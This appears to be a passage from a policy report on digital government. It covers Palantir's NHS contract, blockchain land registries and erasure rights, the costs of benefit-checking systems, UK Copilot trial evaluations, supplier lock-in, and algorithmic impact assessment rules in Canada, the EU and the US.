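A processor's staff may still be able to read the records. *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that NHS England's paperwork had failed to disclose that Palantir employees can see identifiable patient data on the platform. Engineers sometimes need to see real records to repair a system, and the access isn't evidence of misuse, but patients and MPs had to judge the arrangement partly from that paperwork. An access log like Estonia's would have revealed the access earlier if it covered the supplier's staff.

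Critics also object to how the NHS chose Palantir, the firm's other activities and values, and the risk of depending on one supplier. NHS England and Palantir reply that the competition was fair, that the contract has safeguards against dependence, and that the platform is improving care. Marsden (2026), in *Palantir's controversial NHS contract*, reports that MPs and medics dispute its value and effectiveness. Better evidence could settle the argument about effectiveness, but not the one about values. A patient who distrusts Palantir because of its other work won't be reassured that her hospital is the data controller. If she tells her doctor less as a result, her care may suffer.

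The first three years of the contract end in March 2027, and two parliamentary committees wanted it to end then. On 16 November 2026 the health minister, James Frith, told MPs that the government would extend it by two years while it seeks a new contract. EveryDoctor, a doctors' campaign group that opposes the deal, reports in *Palantir and the NHS* that the stated reason was continuity of care. *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026), written for the campaign group Foxglove, calls the announcement a possible big step forward but objects that ministers could have ended the contract now. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that Palantir welcomed the decision and that Frith did not say whether the company may bid again.

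Frith expects the new tender to start in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months. If it starts in July, it will finish around January 2029, leaving about two months to move hospitals to another system before the extension runs out. If it starts in October, it will finish after the extension has ended. An independent review of the platform, led by Imperial College London, won't finish until 2029, which is probably too late to influence the choice.

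### How a blockchain links its entries

X-Road and the NHS platform both leave an institution in charge of each set of records. Some supporters of blockchain hope to do without one. A blockchain relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from data. The same data always give the same hash, and even a small change to the data normally gives a different one.

A toy version is simple enough to check on a calculator. Each of three entries in a land register is written as a number, so "plot 5 belongs to owner 21" becomes 521. An entry's fingerprint is the remainder when 37 times the previous fingerprint, plus the entry's number, is divided by 997. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint counts as zero. The last column shows what happens if somebody later changes the first owner from 21 to 29.

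| Entry | Number | Fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot 5 belongs to owner 21 | 521 | 521 | 529 |
| Plot 5 passes to owner 34 | 534 | 868 | 167 |
| Plot 8 belongs to owner 40 | 840 | 55 | 40 |

For the second entry, 37 × 521 + 534 = 19,811, which leaves 868 when divided by 997. Because each fingerprint depends on the one before, changing the first entry also changes the last fingerprint, from 55 to 40. A forger who alters only the entry leaves a fingerprint that doesn't match it. He can recompute all three, but anyone who wrote down the 55 will notice. In general, if $m_n$ is the new entry and *H* the hash function,

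$$h_n=H(h_{n-1},\,m_n)$$

The toy function is easy to cheat. The forger could replace the first entry with "plot 15 belongs to owner 18". Its number, 1,518, also leaves a remainder of 521, so none of the fingerprints would change. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible fingerprints, and nobody has found two different inputs with the same fingerprint.

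A blockchain usually groups entries into blocks, links each block to the previous one with a hash, and keeps copies on many computers. It needs a rule for who adds the next block. On Bitcoin, computers compete to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. On a permissioned blockchain, an authority decides who may take part. The copies matter as much as the hashes, because a ministry that runs every computer on the network can change an old entry, recompute everything after it and replace all the copies without being detected, unless an outsider has kept an old hash.

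Matching fingerprints show that nobody has altered an entry since the outsider noted the last fingerprint, but not that the entry was true. If plot 5 belonged to owner 17 and a clerk took a bribe to record owner 21, every fingerprint in the table would still match. The chain also can't reveal a sale that nobody registered.

### Does blockchain remove the need to trust officials?

Land registries seemed a promising use for blockchain, because whoever controls the register can steal a house by editing it. In 2015 an American company, Factom, announced a plan to put land titles in Honduras on a blockchain. Its chief executive said that bureaucrats there had been getting into the database and giving themselves beachfront properties. The project had stalled by the end of the year. Victoria Lemieux, who studies archives and records, used the plan as a case study in *Trusting Records* (2016). She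 concluded that blockchain could help protect the integrity of records for the present and near future, but could not guarantee that they were reliable in the first place.

Georgia's project went much further, using blockchain to secure about 1.5 million property titles by 2018. The country's property registry had worked with the company Bitfury since 2016. An official still examines each sale and records the owner in the registry's ordinary database. Software then puts a hash of the document on a permissioned blockchain and regularly copies a summary hash to Bitcoin, which the registry doesn't control. An owner can later hash her own copy of the document and check whether the result matches the recorded hash.

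A blockchain record protects a landowner against an official who later rewrites her title, provided that somebody checks the title against it. She still has to trust the official who registered the title, and she needs a court if two people claim the same plot. Georgia had already reformed its land registry, which was among the world's quickest before its blockchain project started, so the project's success can't show that blockchain repairs a corrupt registry. When Qiuyun Shang and Allison Price described the project in *A Blockchain-Based Land Titling Project in the Republic of Georgia* (2019), its planned second stage, in which software would carry out parts of a sale automatically, had not begun.

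For land records, therefore, blockchain replaces trust in officials only in preventing one kind of fraud, the secret alteration of an old record. That fraud matters most where officials are corrupt, but those officials would have to cooperate in introducing the system. Two countries are too few to establish a pattern, though a wider study supports the same conclusion. *Blockchain for Digital Government* (2019), by David Allessie, Maciej Sobolewski and Lorenzino Vaccari, examined seven European projects, including Georgia's, for the European Commission and found incremental improvements rather than fundamental change.

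A registry that only wants to prove it hasn't changed old records can do so more cheaply than with a full blockchain, by publishing its latest hash somewhere it can't edit. Surety, a company that certifies documents, has published its hashes in the classified advertisements of the *New York Times* since 1995. Georgia uses Bitcoin to do the same thing faster. A full blockchain makes more sense when several organisations must share one record and none will let another keep the master copy.

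### Permanent records and the rights to correct and erase

The permanence of a blockchain record, which protects a landowner, can harm someone whose record is wrong or out of date. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, adopted draft guidance on this in April 2025 and the final version on 7 July 2026. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) advises organisations, as a general rule, not to put personal data on a blockchain, and says that technical impossibility does not excuse breaking the GDPR.

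Correcting a blockchain record is sometimes easy, because a later entry can cancel an earlier one. The earlier entry stays visible, though, which is fine for a misspelt street name but bad for a false accusation of fraud. Erasing data is harder, because every computer with a copy would have to delete it and agree on the change.

The usual remedy is to keep the record in an ordinary database and put only a hash of it on the chain. A plain hash isn't safe enough. If the record is a nine-digit identity number, there are only a billion possibilities, and a computer that hashes ten million a second will find the right one within 100 seconds. The registry therefore adds a long secret random number to the record before hashing it. To erase someone's data, it deletes both the record and the secret number, after which nobody should be able to connect the hash to a person.

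The EDPB treats such a hash as personal data while the record and the secret number still exist. It also warns that, because the chain is kept forever, a method that is safe today may later be broken. Its advice isn't entirely consistent, since it accepts keyed hashes in one passage as a way to prove that a record exists but in another advises against putting personal data on a chain in hashed form at all. A registry could avoid the difficulty with a "perfectly hiding" cryptographic commitment, a value that reveals nothing about the record once the registry has deleted the record and the secret used to check it.

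If the record is kept off the chain, the registry again has an ordinary database with an administrator who can lose, leak or delete files. If he deletes a title, the hash can help an owner who kept her own copy and the secret number to prove that the copy is genuine, but it can't restore the title for anyone else. The more completely a public body protects the right to erasure, the less it gains from using a blockchain. The EDPB recommends that organisations consider other tools if they don't need such strong protection against alteration.

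Critics complained during the consultation that the draft favoured permissioned blockchains, and some thought it would ban Bitcoin. The EDPB (2026) attributed most of the critical comments to misunderstandings of the GDPR or to matters outside its remit, and mainly clarified terms. It still prefers permissioned chains because they make it easier to identify who is responsible for the data. That is a good reason for a public body to prefer them too, since it has to answer requests for correction whatever technology it uses. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), the final advice is that an organisation with no technical way to guarantee the right retention period should put no personal data on the chain.

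Some public records are supposed to last. The European Data Protection Board accepts that a law may require blockchain for a property register and limit people's rights, if the limits are necessary and proportionate. The EU Court of Justice considered a similar problem in a 2017 case about an ordinary company register. Salvatore Manni, an Italian builder, blamed poor sales of his holiday homes on the register, which still linked him to a company that had gone bankrupt years before. The court held that he had no general right to have the entry erased, but that countries could let people ask, case by case and after enough time, for access to be limited to those with a specific interest. An office can limit access to a database it controls, but not to a name written in plain text on a public blockchain, because strangers already hold copies.

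## Cost: who pays, and for what

Limiting access to a register, logging who looks at it and correcting false entries all cost money, which a public body then can't spend on nurses or housing. Cost is therefore an ethical matter even when no money is wasted. A pound spent on a fraud system should do at least as much good as it would have done elsewhere, and the people who would have gained from spending it elsewhere rarely have a say in the decision.

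A change that saves an agency money can also burden citizens. Suppose a benefits office saves £1 million a year by closing its telephone line. If 200,000 claimants each spend an extra hour on the website, and an hour of their time is worth £12, they lose time worth £2.4 million in total. The office's accounts will show only the £1 million saving, because budgets do not include the administrative burden on citizens.

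| Kind of cost | Examples | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Building the software, moving old records into it | The agency |
| Running | Licences, hosting, repairs, staff who check the output | The agency, every year |
| Shifted | Hours spent finding old payslips, calls from confused claimants | Claimants and front-line staff |
| Failure and redress | Refunds, compensation, lawyers, inquiries | Those harmed, then taxpayers, often years later |

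Agencies tend to plan better for buying digital systems than for running them. Beyond the Vote's *Rewiring the state* (2026) summarises a report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which put the UK government's digital spending at £26 billion a year. Only 43–46% of this comes from day-to-day running budgets, and the rest comes from investment budgets. The committee wants the running share to reach 75% because software needs constant upkeep. Contractors, who earn three times a civil servant's salary, account for 40% of the cost of digital staff.

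The cost of failure is the easiest to leave out because it may never arise. Robodebt was supposed to raise A$1.7 billion but cost taxpayers about A$1.1 billion.

### A balance for a checking system

A fuller account of a checking system would start with the overpayments it recovers and subtract all four kinds of cost. Let $n_r$ be the number of people it flags rightly and $n_w$ the number it flags wrongly. Then the balance is

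$$B=n_r(V-c)-n_w(c+aA+h+qR)-F$$

where *V* is the average overpayment recovered, *c* the cost of an investigation, *a* the share of wrongly flagged people who appeal, *A* the cost of an appeal, *h* the hardship from a wrongful stop, *q* the chance that the scheme ends in redress, *R* the redress per person, and *F* the cost of the software.

In the earlier invented example, the agency paid 100,000 claims, correctly flagged 1,800 people and wrongly flagged 4,900. The other figures here are also invented.

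| Item | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayments recovered | 1,800 at £1,000 | +£1,800,000 |
| Software | One year | −£200,000 |
| Investigations | 6,700 at £60 | −£402,000 |
| Appeals | 10% of 4,900 people, at £400 | −£196,000 |
| Wrongful stops | 4,900 at £100 of hardship | −£490,000 |
| Expected redress | 10% chance of paying 4,900 people £1,000 each | −£490,000 |
| Balance | | +£22,000 |

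(Redress would make up for some of the hardship, so the two rows overlap, but only by about £49,000.)

In a year without a lawsuit, the agency's accounts would show a surplus of about £1 million, because they exclude the last two costs. With those costs included, the balance is close to zero, and whether the scheme gains or loses money depends on the chance of redress. The surplus is £512,000 if that chance is zero and disappears at just over 10%, while at 30% the scheme loses £958,000. The agency can estimate the average overpayment from past cases and count wrong flags in a trial, but nobody can measure in advance how likely a court is to find the scheme unlawful.

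That guess matters much less if the system is more accurate. If the agency wrongly flagged 1% of correctly paid people instead of 5%, the balance would be about £1.2 million, and it would stay positive even if the agency had to pay redress to everyone it wrongly flagged. Robodebt did worse than this model allows for, because the government also had to refund people who may really have owed something.

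The £100 for hardship is a value judgement too. It averages the hardship of a family that borrows from a relative for a week with that of a family that loses its home, and no amount of money recovered from other people makes up for the second family's loss. A positive balance is therefore not enough to justify a scheme, although a negative one is a good reason to drop it.

### What AI assistants save

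AI assistants are meant to save staff time, which is harder to measure than recovered overpayments. British departments have published several evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a large language model to programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams.

The largest trial gave Copilot to 20,000 officials in 12 organisations between October and December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 days a year. This figure comes from a survey in which 7,115 users picked a range for the time they saved, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, except the highest range, which they counted as 60 minutes.

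Nobody timed the work or asked a comparison group, and nearly two thirds of licence holders didn't answer the survey. If none of them saved any time, the average saving would be only 9 minutes. That is an extreme assumption, but about a fifth of licence holders weren't using Copilot in a given month.

The Department for Business and Trade took part in this trial and also evaluated its own 1,000 Copilot licences in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). For a week, staff recorded in a diary how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. If they didn't use the output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the analysts counted all the time spent on it as lost.

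| Task | Hours saved, unadjusted | Hours saved, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

This adjustment removes some flattering results, but it may be too harsh, because notes of a meeting can be useful even if nobody would otherwise have written them.

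The evaluators also watched 11 people work. Those with Copilot summarised reports better and faster than the others, in about 13 minutes rather than 42, but they were slower at analysing data in Excel and did it worse. With so few people, differences in skill could explain either result.

The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. This doesn't necessarily contradict the larger trial, because the two studies mostly measured different things. The Government Digital Service asked users how much time they saved, and acknowledged that it couldn't tell how they had spent it. The department also looked for an effect on the work itself, and colleagues without Copilot had noticed none. But it interviewed only six of those colleagues, and measuring productivity was not a key aim, so its result doesn't show that Copilot fails to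 help.

The studies' results differ for some tasks. In the cross-government survey, scheduling meetings with Copilot saved 9 minutes, while in the diaries it added more than half an hour. The diaries included only 14 cases of scheduling, so neither figure deserves much confidence.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, published in January 2026, is a stronger study. Analysts surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 staff without a licence, and adjusted for differences in grade, job and enthusiasm for AI. They estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. The comparison group makes this more credible than the 26-minute estimate, but both groups still reported their own times, and the department had no measurements from before the trial. It also gave licences to volunteers and people their colleagues nominated, who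 may have been quicker workers to begin with.

If the estimate of 19 minutes saved per person per day is accurate, an office of 24 people frees about one full working day of staff time daily. The department saves money only if it then employs one person fewer, and the public gains if the team does an extra person's work. Some users told the Department for Work and Pensions that they had used the time for more valuable tasks, such as planning. At the Department for Business and Trade, some had used it for training or a lunchtime walk, which benefits them but doesn't shorten the public's wait for decisions.

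A survey of 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries also suggests that managers are not using AI to get much more work out of their teams. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) found that 79% of users thought AI had made them more productive, but only 29% thought it had increased what was expected of them. The sample came from a website that pays people to take surveys, so it probably over-represents people who are comfortable with technology.

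More specialised tools may do better. Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* reports that government programmers said coding assistants saved them 56 minutes a day, although the evaluation warned that their estimates might be too optimistic. Probation officers in England and Wales now use Justice Transcribe to take notes in meetings with people under supervision. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports an estimate that it could save 450,000 staff hours a year, roughly the hours of 280 full-time staff. According to the National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement*, the aim is to free time for rehabilitation and public protection. If the tool works, officers should therefore see people more often, and reoffending should eventually fall.

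The Copilot trials also tested the tools of late 2024 and early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Governments are expanding their use of these tools without waiting for better evidence. In June, *Microsoft rolls out Copilot AI tools* (Hale, 2026) reported that NHS England was giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a pilot with 30,000. A rollout of that size would allow a proper experiment at low cost if NHS England assigned the early licences by lottery and measured finished work instead of asking staff how much time they saved.

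### The £45 billion estimate

The UK government's *State of digital government review* (January 2025) said that full digitisation could bring savings and productivity benefits of over £45 billion a year, or 4–7% of public spending. The government's press release on early results from the Copilot trial linked them to this target.

The £45 billion is an estimate by analysts, not a sum of the results of such trials. According to a minister's explanation reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), they estimated £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud. They had studied the civil service and scaled the results up to the whole public sector, which includes hospitals and schools. That step is doubtful, since nurses and teachers spend much less of their day than ministry officials on paperwork that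 software can take over.

The estimate also excludes the cost of achieving the savings. The minister wrote that they would need "substantial" investment, which the government was still working out, and that a sizeable but unspecified share would be cash. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* reports that Laura Gilbert, who used to lead the government's Incubator for AI, told MPs the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess". The Treasury left the figure out of its 2025 spending plans. Asked why, a minister called it a long-term estimate of potential benefits, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025).

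Departments have reported much smaller savings so far. HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026) lists £9.2 billion of efficiencies, of which technology and digital transformation contributed £366 million, or 4%. Some digital projects are probably counted under "policy and service redesign", but even if all £2.6 billion in that category were digital, the total would be about £3 billion, less than 7% of the £45 billion. The figures are not quite comparable, because the £45 billion estimate covers more of the public sector and includes benefits that never become cash.

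The Treasury's figures are more useful than the headline because they subtract the cost of making each saving. However, departments supplied them, and the National Audit Office has not audited them. They include £24 million that the Department for Work and Pensions saved by improving its online services so that fewer people telephoned. Everyone gained if the people who stopped calling found their answers faster online, but the department would have saved the same amount on calls if they had given up.

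### Dependence on a few suppliers

A low purchase price can also lead to high running costs later. Once an agency has put its records into a supplier's system, trained its staff on it and connected other software to it, leaving becomes expensive. Economists call this lock-in. If a rival would charge $p_r$ a year, switching costs *S* and the next contract lasts *T* years, the agency gains nothing by leaving until the current supplier charges more than

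$$p_r+\frac{S}{T}$$

Suppose a rival offers a city a system for £800,000 a year, but moving to it would cost £1.5 million. Over a five-year contract, the current supplier could charge up to £1.1 million a year, 37.5% more than its rival, before switching would save the city money.

The supplier can use the same advantage to refuse ethical terms. The city may want error rates for each group, an independent audit or a log of which engineers have viewed personal records. If the supplier declines, the city has to accept the refusal or pay £1.5 million to leave. The city would have had more bargaining power before it signed the first contract, when several companies wanted its business.

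Parts of the British market are very concentrated. In *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) put Microsoft's contracts since 2018 at over £1 billion, more than the rest of the market combined. That is nearly three times the total for Palantir, the second-largest supplier. One of the 17 people they interviewed who work on public sector AI described councils as "at the mercy of vendors", because a council can ask for a change to a product but has no guarantee of getting it soon.

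Government spends about £10 billion a year on cloud computing, or renting computers and storage from companies. Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* reports that in March 2026 HMRC gave Amazon Web Services, the only bidder, a ten-year contract worth £472 million. HMRC had no competing offer to compare, though that doesn't prove it overpaid. This lack of competing offers is part of the reason there is little evidence on how much lock-in raises prices.

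Weak buying skills make the problem worse. MPs noted that a new centre for digital purchasing would have 24 experts, compared with about 6,000 commercial staff across government, most of them generalists, according to Civil Service World's *Government 'lacks capability' to address longstanding digital procurement issues*.

One remedy is to build shared tools in-house, as the government did with Consult and Justice Transcribe. An in-house team can fix problems that officials report, and the government can offer the tool to every department without negotiating each time. But Consult ran on an OpenAI model, so the government still depended on a supplier for the most difficult part. It can reduce that dependence by designing the tool so that staff can swap models, and by testing a second model regularly.

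Open-source code, which anyone may read, use and change, lets a government hire a different company to maintain the same system. Estonia's X-Road works this way. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wants the law to make public bodies prefer such software. Maintenance still costs money even when the licence is free, though, and a council with no programmers may come to depend on whichever firm maintains the code.

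An exit clause lets an agency end a contract early, but the agency also needs another system working on the day the old contract ends. In June 2026, before the government announced the extension of Palantir's NHS contract, the committee urged it to use the 2027 break clause, publish a costed exit plan by the end of 2026, and build a replacement or buy one from a British company. A buyer should plan the exit before signing. The contract can require the supplier to hand over records in a format that rivals can read and to help with the move. The agency can test the handover by moving one hospital while the contract still has years to run.

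## Rules for assessing systems before they are used

Many governments now want public bodies to check for risks such as wrongful refusals and leaks of personal data before they use a system, much as an agency might test its exit from a supplier before signing a contract. Their main tool is the impact assessment. Riskier systems carry stricter duties, so software that stops benefits needs many more checks than software that sorts post.

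Governments can instead rely on voluntary principles. The UK has five for AI (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and contestability), which are not backed by statute. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, point out that voluntary guidance can describe good practice in more detail than a law does, but an organisation that ignores it faces no penalty.

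Another approach is an outright ban, such as the Dutch State Commission's proposed halt to data-driven profiling. A ban requires no risk scoring, so nobody can get a bad system placed in a lower risk category. But it also stops the useful systems it covers, and officials would still argue over whether something like HMRC's travel match counts as profiling. Scaling the duties to the risk avoids these problems if the risk is rated honestly, but the body that wants the system usually does the rating.

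### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and is one of the oldest rules of this kind. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. It covers software that makes or supports a decision about a client, even if it only gives an officer a score or a summary. Having an official approve the decision therefore doesn't exempt a department from the directive.

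The directive also covers software that follows fixed rules, as long as it replaces or assists someone's judgement. It excludes plain calculations and simple legal criteria such as a minimum age. Robodebt's averaging was only arithmetic, but it replaced an officer's judgement about whether a debt existed, so a rule like this should have covered it. A department that wanted to avoid the assessment could still have called it a calculation.

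The directive has other, clearer gaps. The law that set up the Canada Revenue Agency puts the agency outside the directive. This is a large omission, because tax authorities ran both the Dutch childcare benefit checks and HMRC's travel match. The directive also exempts national security systems and systems from before April 2020 that have not been significantly modified. It does not cover AI that supports policy decisions, although the guide suggests that departments comply voluntarily.

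### Scoring a benefits system

Canadian federal departments must fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, at the start of a system's design phase and again before launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce that risk, worth up to 77.

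Suppose a department plans to use software that flags rent benefit claims likely to contain errors. The software was trained on past cases and uses records from three agencies. When it flags a claim, an officer may suspend payments for weeks. The last column gives invented scores for this software.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Rent benefit system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
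| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 29 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 98 |

If *R* is the risk score and *M* the mitigation score, the final percentage is

$$\frac{R}{169}\ \text{ if } M<0.8\times 77,\qquad \frac{0.85R}{169}\ \text{ otherwise}$$

A result up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% is Level II (moderate), up to 75% is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high). With 60 mitigation points, the rent benefit system scores 98 out of 169, or 58%, which puts it at Level III. The mitigation threshold is 61.6 points, so two more points would lower the result to 49% and put the system at Level II.

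The duties at each level in the table come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description | Notice and a published description |
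| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A person decides | A person decides |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

At Level I, the department must publish a general explanation of common results, while at the higher levels it must explain refusals to the people refused. Duties at every level include getting legal advice, testing for bias and telling people how they can challenge a decision.

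With the two extra mitigation points, the department would therefore not need its head's approval or a person to make the final decision. Rewarding safeguards makes sense, since a well-run system is less dangerous. But a sharp threshold gives a department whose risk score is a little over 50% a strong reason to find two more points, perhaps by describing its existing practices more generously.

A system's risk score can also fall because the department lacks information, since the secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. If the department could not answer the questions on which the rent benefit system had earned 14 points, the system's score would fall to 84, which is also Level II, without any new safeguard. This could easily happen with purchased software, since more than half of the suppliers that Kuehnert and colleagues examined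 revealed almost nothing useful about their training data. Giving unknown answers the highest score instead would encourage departments to press suppliers for the information.

The weighting may also give simple software with serious effects too low a score. Data can add 55 points, almost as many as the decision and its impact together (60). A system with the maximum for decision and impact and zero everywhere else would get 36%, which is only Level II, though no real system would score zero everywhere else.

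Expert review is the main protection against an overly favourable score. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells reviewers to check the answers behind the score against the evidence, and to continue only once the department has dealt with any discrepancies. The department must publish the review, or a plain summary, before launch. However, the department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, which the guide lists as a possible conflict of interest. Reviewers don't have to reproduce the system's results, so they may miss an error that shows up only in the data.

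### Publication and compliance in Canada

Departments were slow to publish assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited an early newspaper report that only one had appeared, from the Treasury Board itself. By August 2024 there were 22, nearly half of them concerning the immigration department, according to *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) by the World Privacy Forum, a research group. The World Privacy Forum also reports that assessments improve when lawyers and specialists in the service work on them alongside programmers.

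Twenty-two assessments in five years looks low for 97 institutions. Canada's algorithm register later listed 409 systems, but many of them make no decisions about clients, so subtracting 22 from 409 does not give the number of missing assessments.

The assessments published on the Government of Canada's open data portal include those for a hiring pilot, tools for privately sponsored refugee applications, and a machine learning system used on Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit. The government placed the Employment Insurance system at Level I under an older questionnaire, so it needed no special training or approval. A low rating can be correct if a system only sorts routine paperwork. But MiDAS also handled unemployment benefits, so the type of benefit is a poor guide to the risk, which depends on what the software may do to a claim.

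The government reviews the directive regularly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation document, found that the rules paid too little attention to whether a department had good reason to automate. The questionnaire now asks departments for their reasons for automating.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) dealt with compliance. The secretariat proposed that a senior official approve a summary of how each system meets the rules and send it to the secretariat before launch, and that the secretariat publish an annual overview. The need for this proposal after five years suggests the secretariat had no regular way to check who was complying. It also wanted departments to record complaints and cases where staff overrode the software,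 and to use these records to correct faults. But it proposed dropping the duty to release government-owned source code, because no other federal code had to be released.

The updated directive came out in June 2025, according to a presentation on the website of NAPPO, a North American plant health organisation. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on applying an American risk framework in Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply. It is too early to know whether compliance has improved.

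### Public benefits under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to their risk. The banned uses include some forms of social scoring (rating people on their behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment). The next tier, high-risk uses, includes AI that public authorities use to decide whether someone is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

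Under the Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. The public body that uses the system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee it and tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them.

Under Article 27, a public body must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using most kinds of high-risk system. For the rent benefit software, the body would have to describe where the software fits into its work, how long and how often it will be used, which groups it could affect and how it could harm them. It would also have to say who oversees the software and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The body reports the results to the national authority that supervises the market and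 puts a summary in an EU database. It doesn't need the authority's approval, so it can report a serious risk and still use the system.

The Dutch government already had a similar tool, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment. After a pilot, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) still had to work out whether and how to align it with Article 27, and how it relates to other assessments public bodies complete. The pilot's report recommended sharing results between municipalities that use the same algorithm. Sharing would save work, but an algorithm that is fair in Amsterdam may not be fair in a town with different residents.

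The Act covers less technology than Canada's directive. Its definition of AI generally leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so the high-risk duties probably would not have applied to Robodebt, MiDAS or BOSCO. Penalties may also be weak, because each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties were due to start applying to uses such as public benefits on 2 August 2026. Prabhakar and colleagues note that Regulation 2026/1744 revised the schedule. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first is for uses such as benefits, a delay of 16 months. The second is for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

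The European Commission argued that the technical standards were late and that many countries had not yet set up their supervisory authorities. Companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly how. Digital rights groups objected that the delay leaves people unprotected while governments keep buying these systems, and that it rewards those who missed their deadlines.

The Commission's argument is persuasive for suppliers, who need to know what counts as adequate testing. It is weaker for Article 27, because a city can list whom its software could harm and where they can complain without a technical standard. A thorough assessment also requires information from the supplier, whose duty to provide it has been postponed too. However, a public body can still do the assessment now and make providing that information a condition of purchase. The GDPR also still requires an assessment of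 data protection risks for high-risk processing, which partly overlaps with the Article 27 assessment.

### High-impact AI in US agencies

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so its rules for agencies come largely from the White House. The main document is the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, binding or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. The definition also covers access to important government services.

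Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, expected benefits, data, possible harms and costs. Someone in the agency who did not build the system must review it, and an official must accept the remaining risk in writing. The agency must then monitor the system, train staff, keep human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to apply these practices to existing systems or stop using those systems.

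An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more requirements for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that meeting them would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency then has 30 days to inform the budget office.

Some exceptions are sensible, for example when an agency needs a forecasting model during a hurricane. But the officer who grants waivers is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, and nobody outside the agency has to agree first, which weakens the process. Agencies can also argue that their software isn't the "principal basis" for a decision because it is only one of several things an official considers. The memorandum also doesn't bind state governments acting on their own, such as Michigan, which ran MiDAS.

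These rules are also easier to undo than a statute. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI in January 2025, and a later president could replace this memorandum just as quickly.

### A voluntary test in the Netherlands

The Dutch government declined to make a discrimination test compulsory. DutchNews' *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission's push* (2026) describes the test, which the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism developed. In four group sessions, staff of a public body check their own procedures for places where they might treat people unfairly because of their background. Customs, the city of Arnhem and the student finance agency DUO tried it in 2024. Parliament then asked for all public service providers to use it.

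On 19 May 2026 the home affairs minister, Pieter Heerma, decided that the test would stay voluntary. He argued that it was too new, that compulsion could weaken its effect, and that some organisations already had an equivalent. Roughly 40 public bodies had used the test in the previous six months. The ministry will spend more than €4.3 million on training, coaches and other encouragement between 2026 and 2030.

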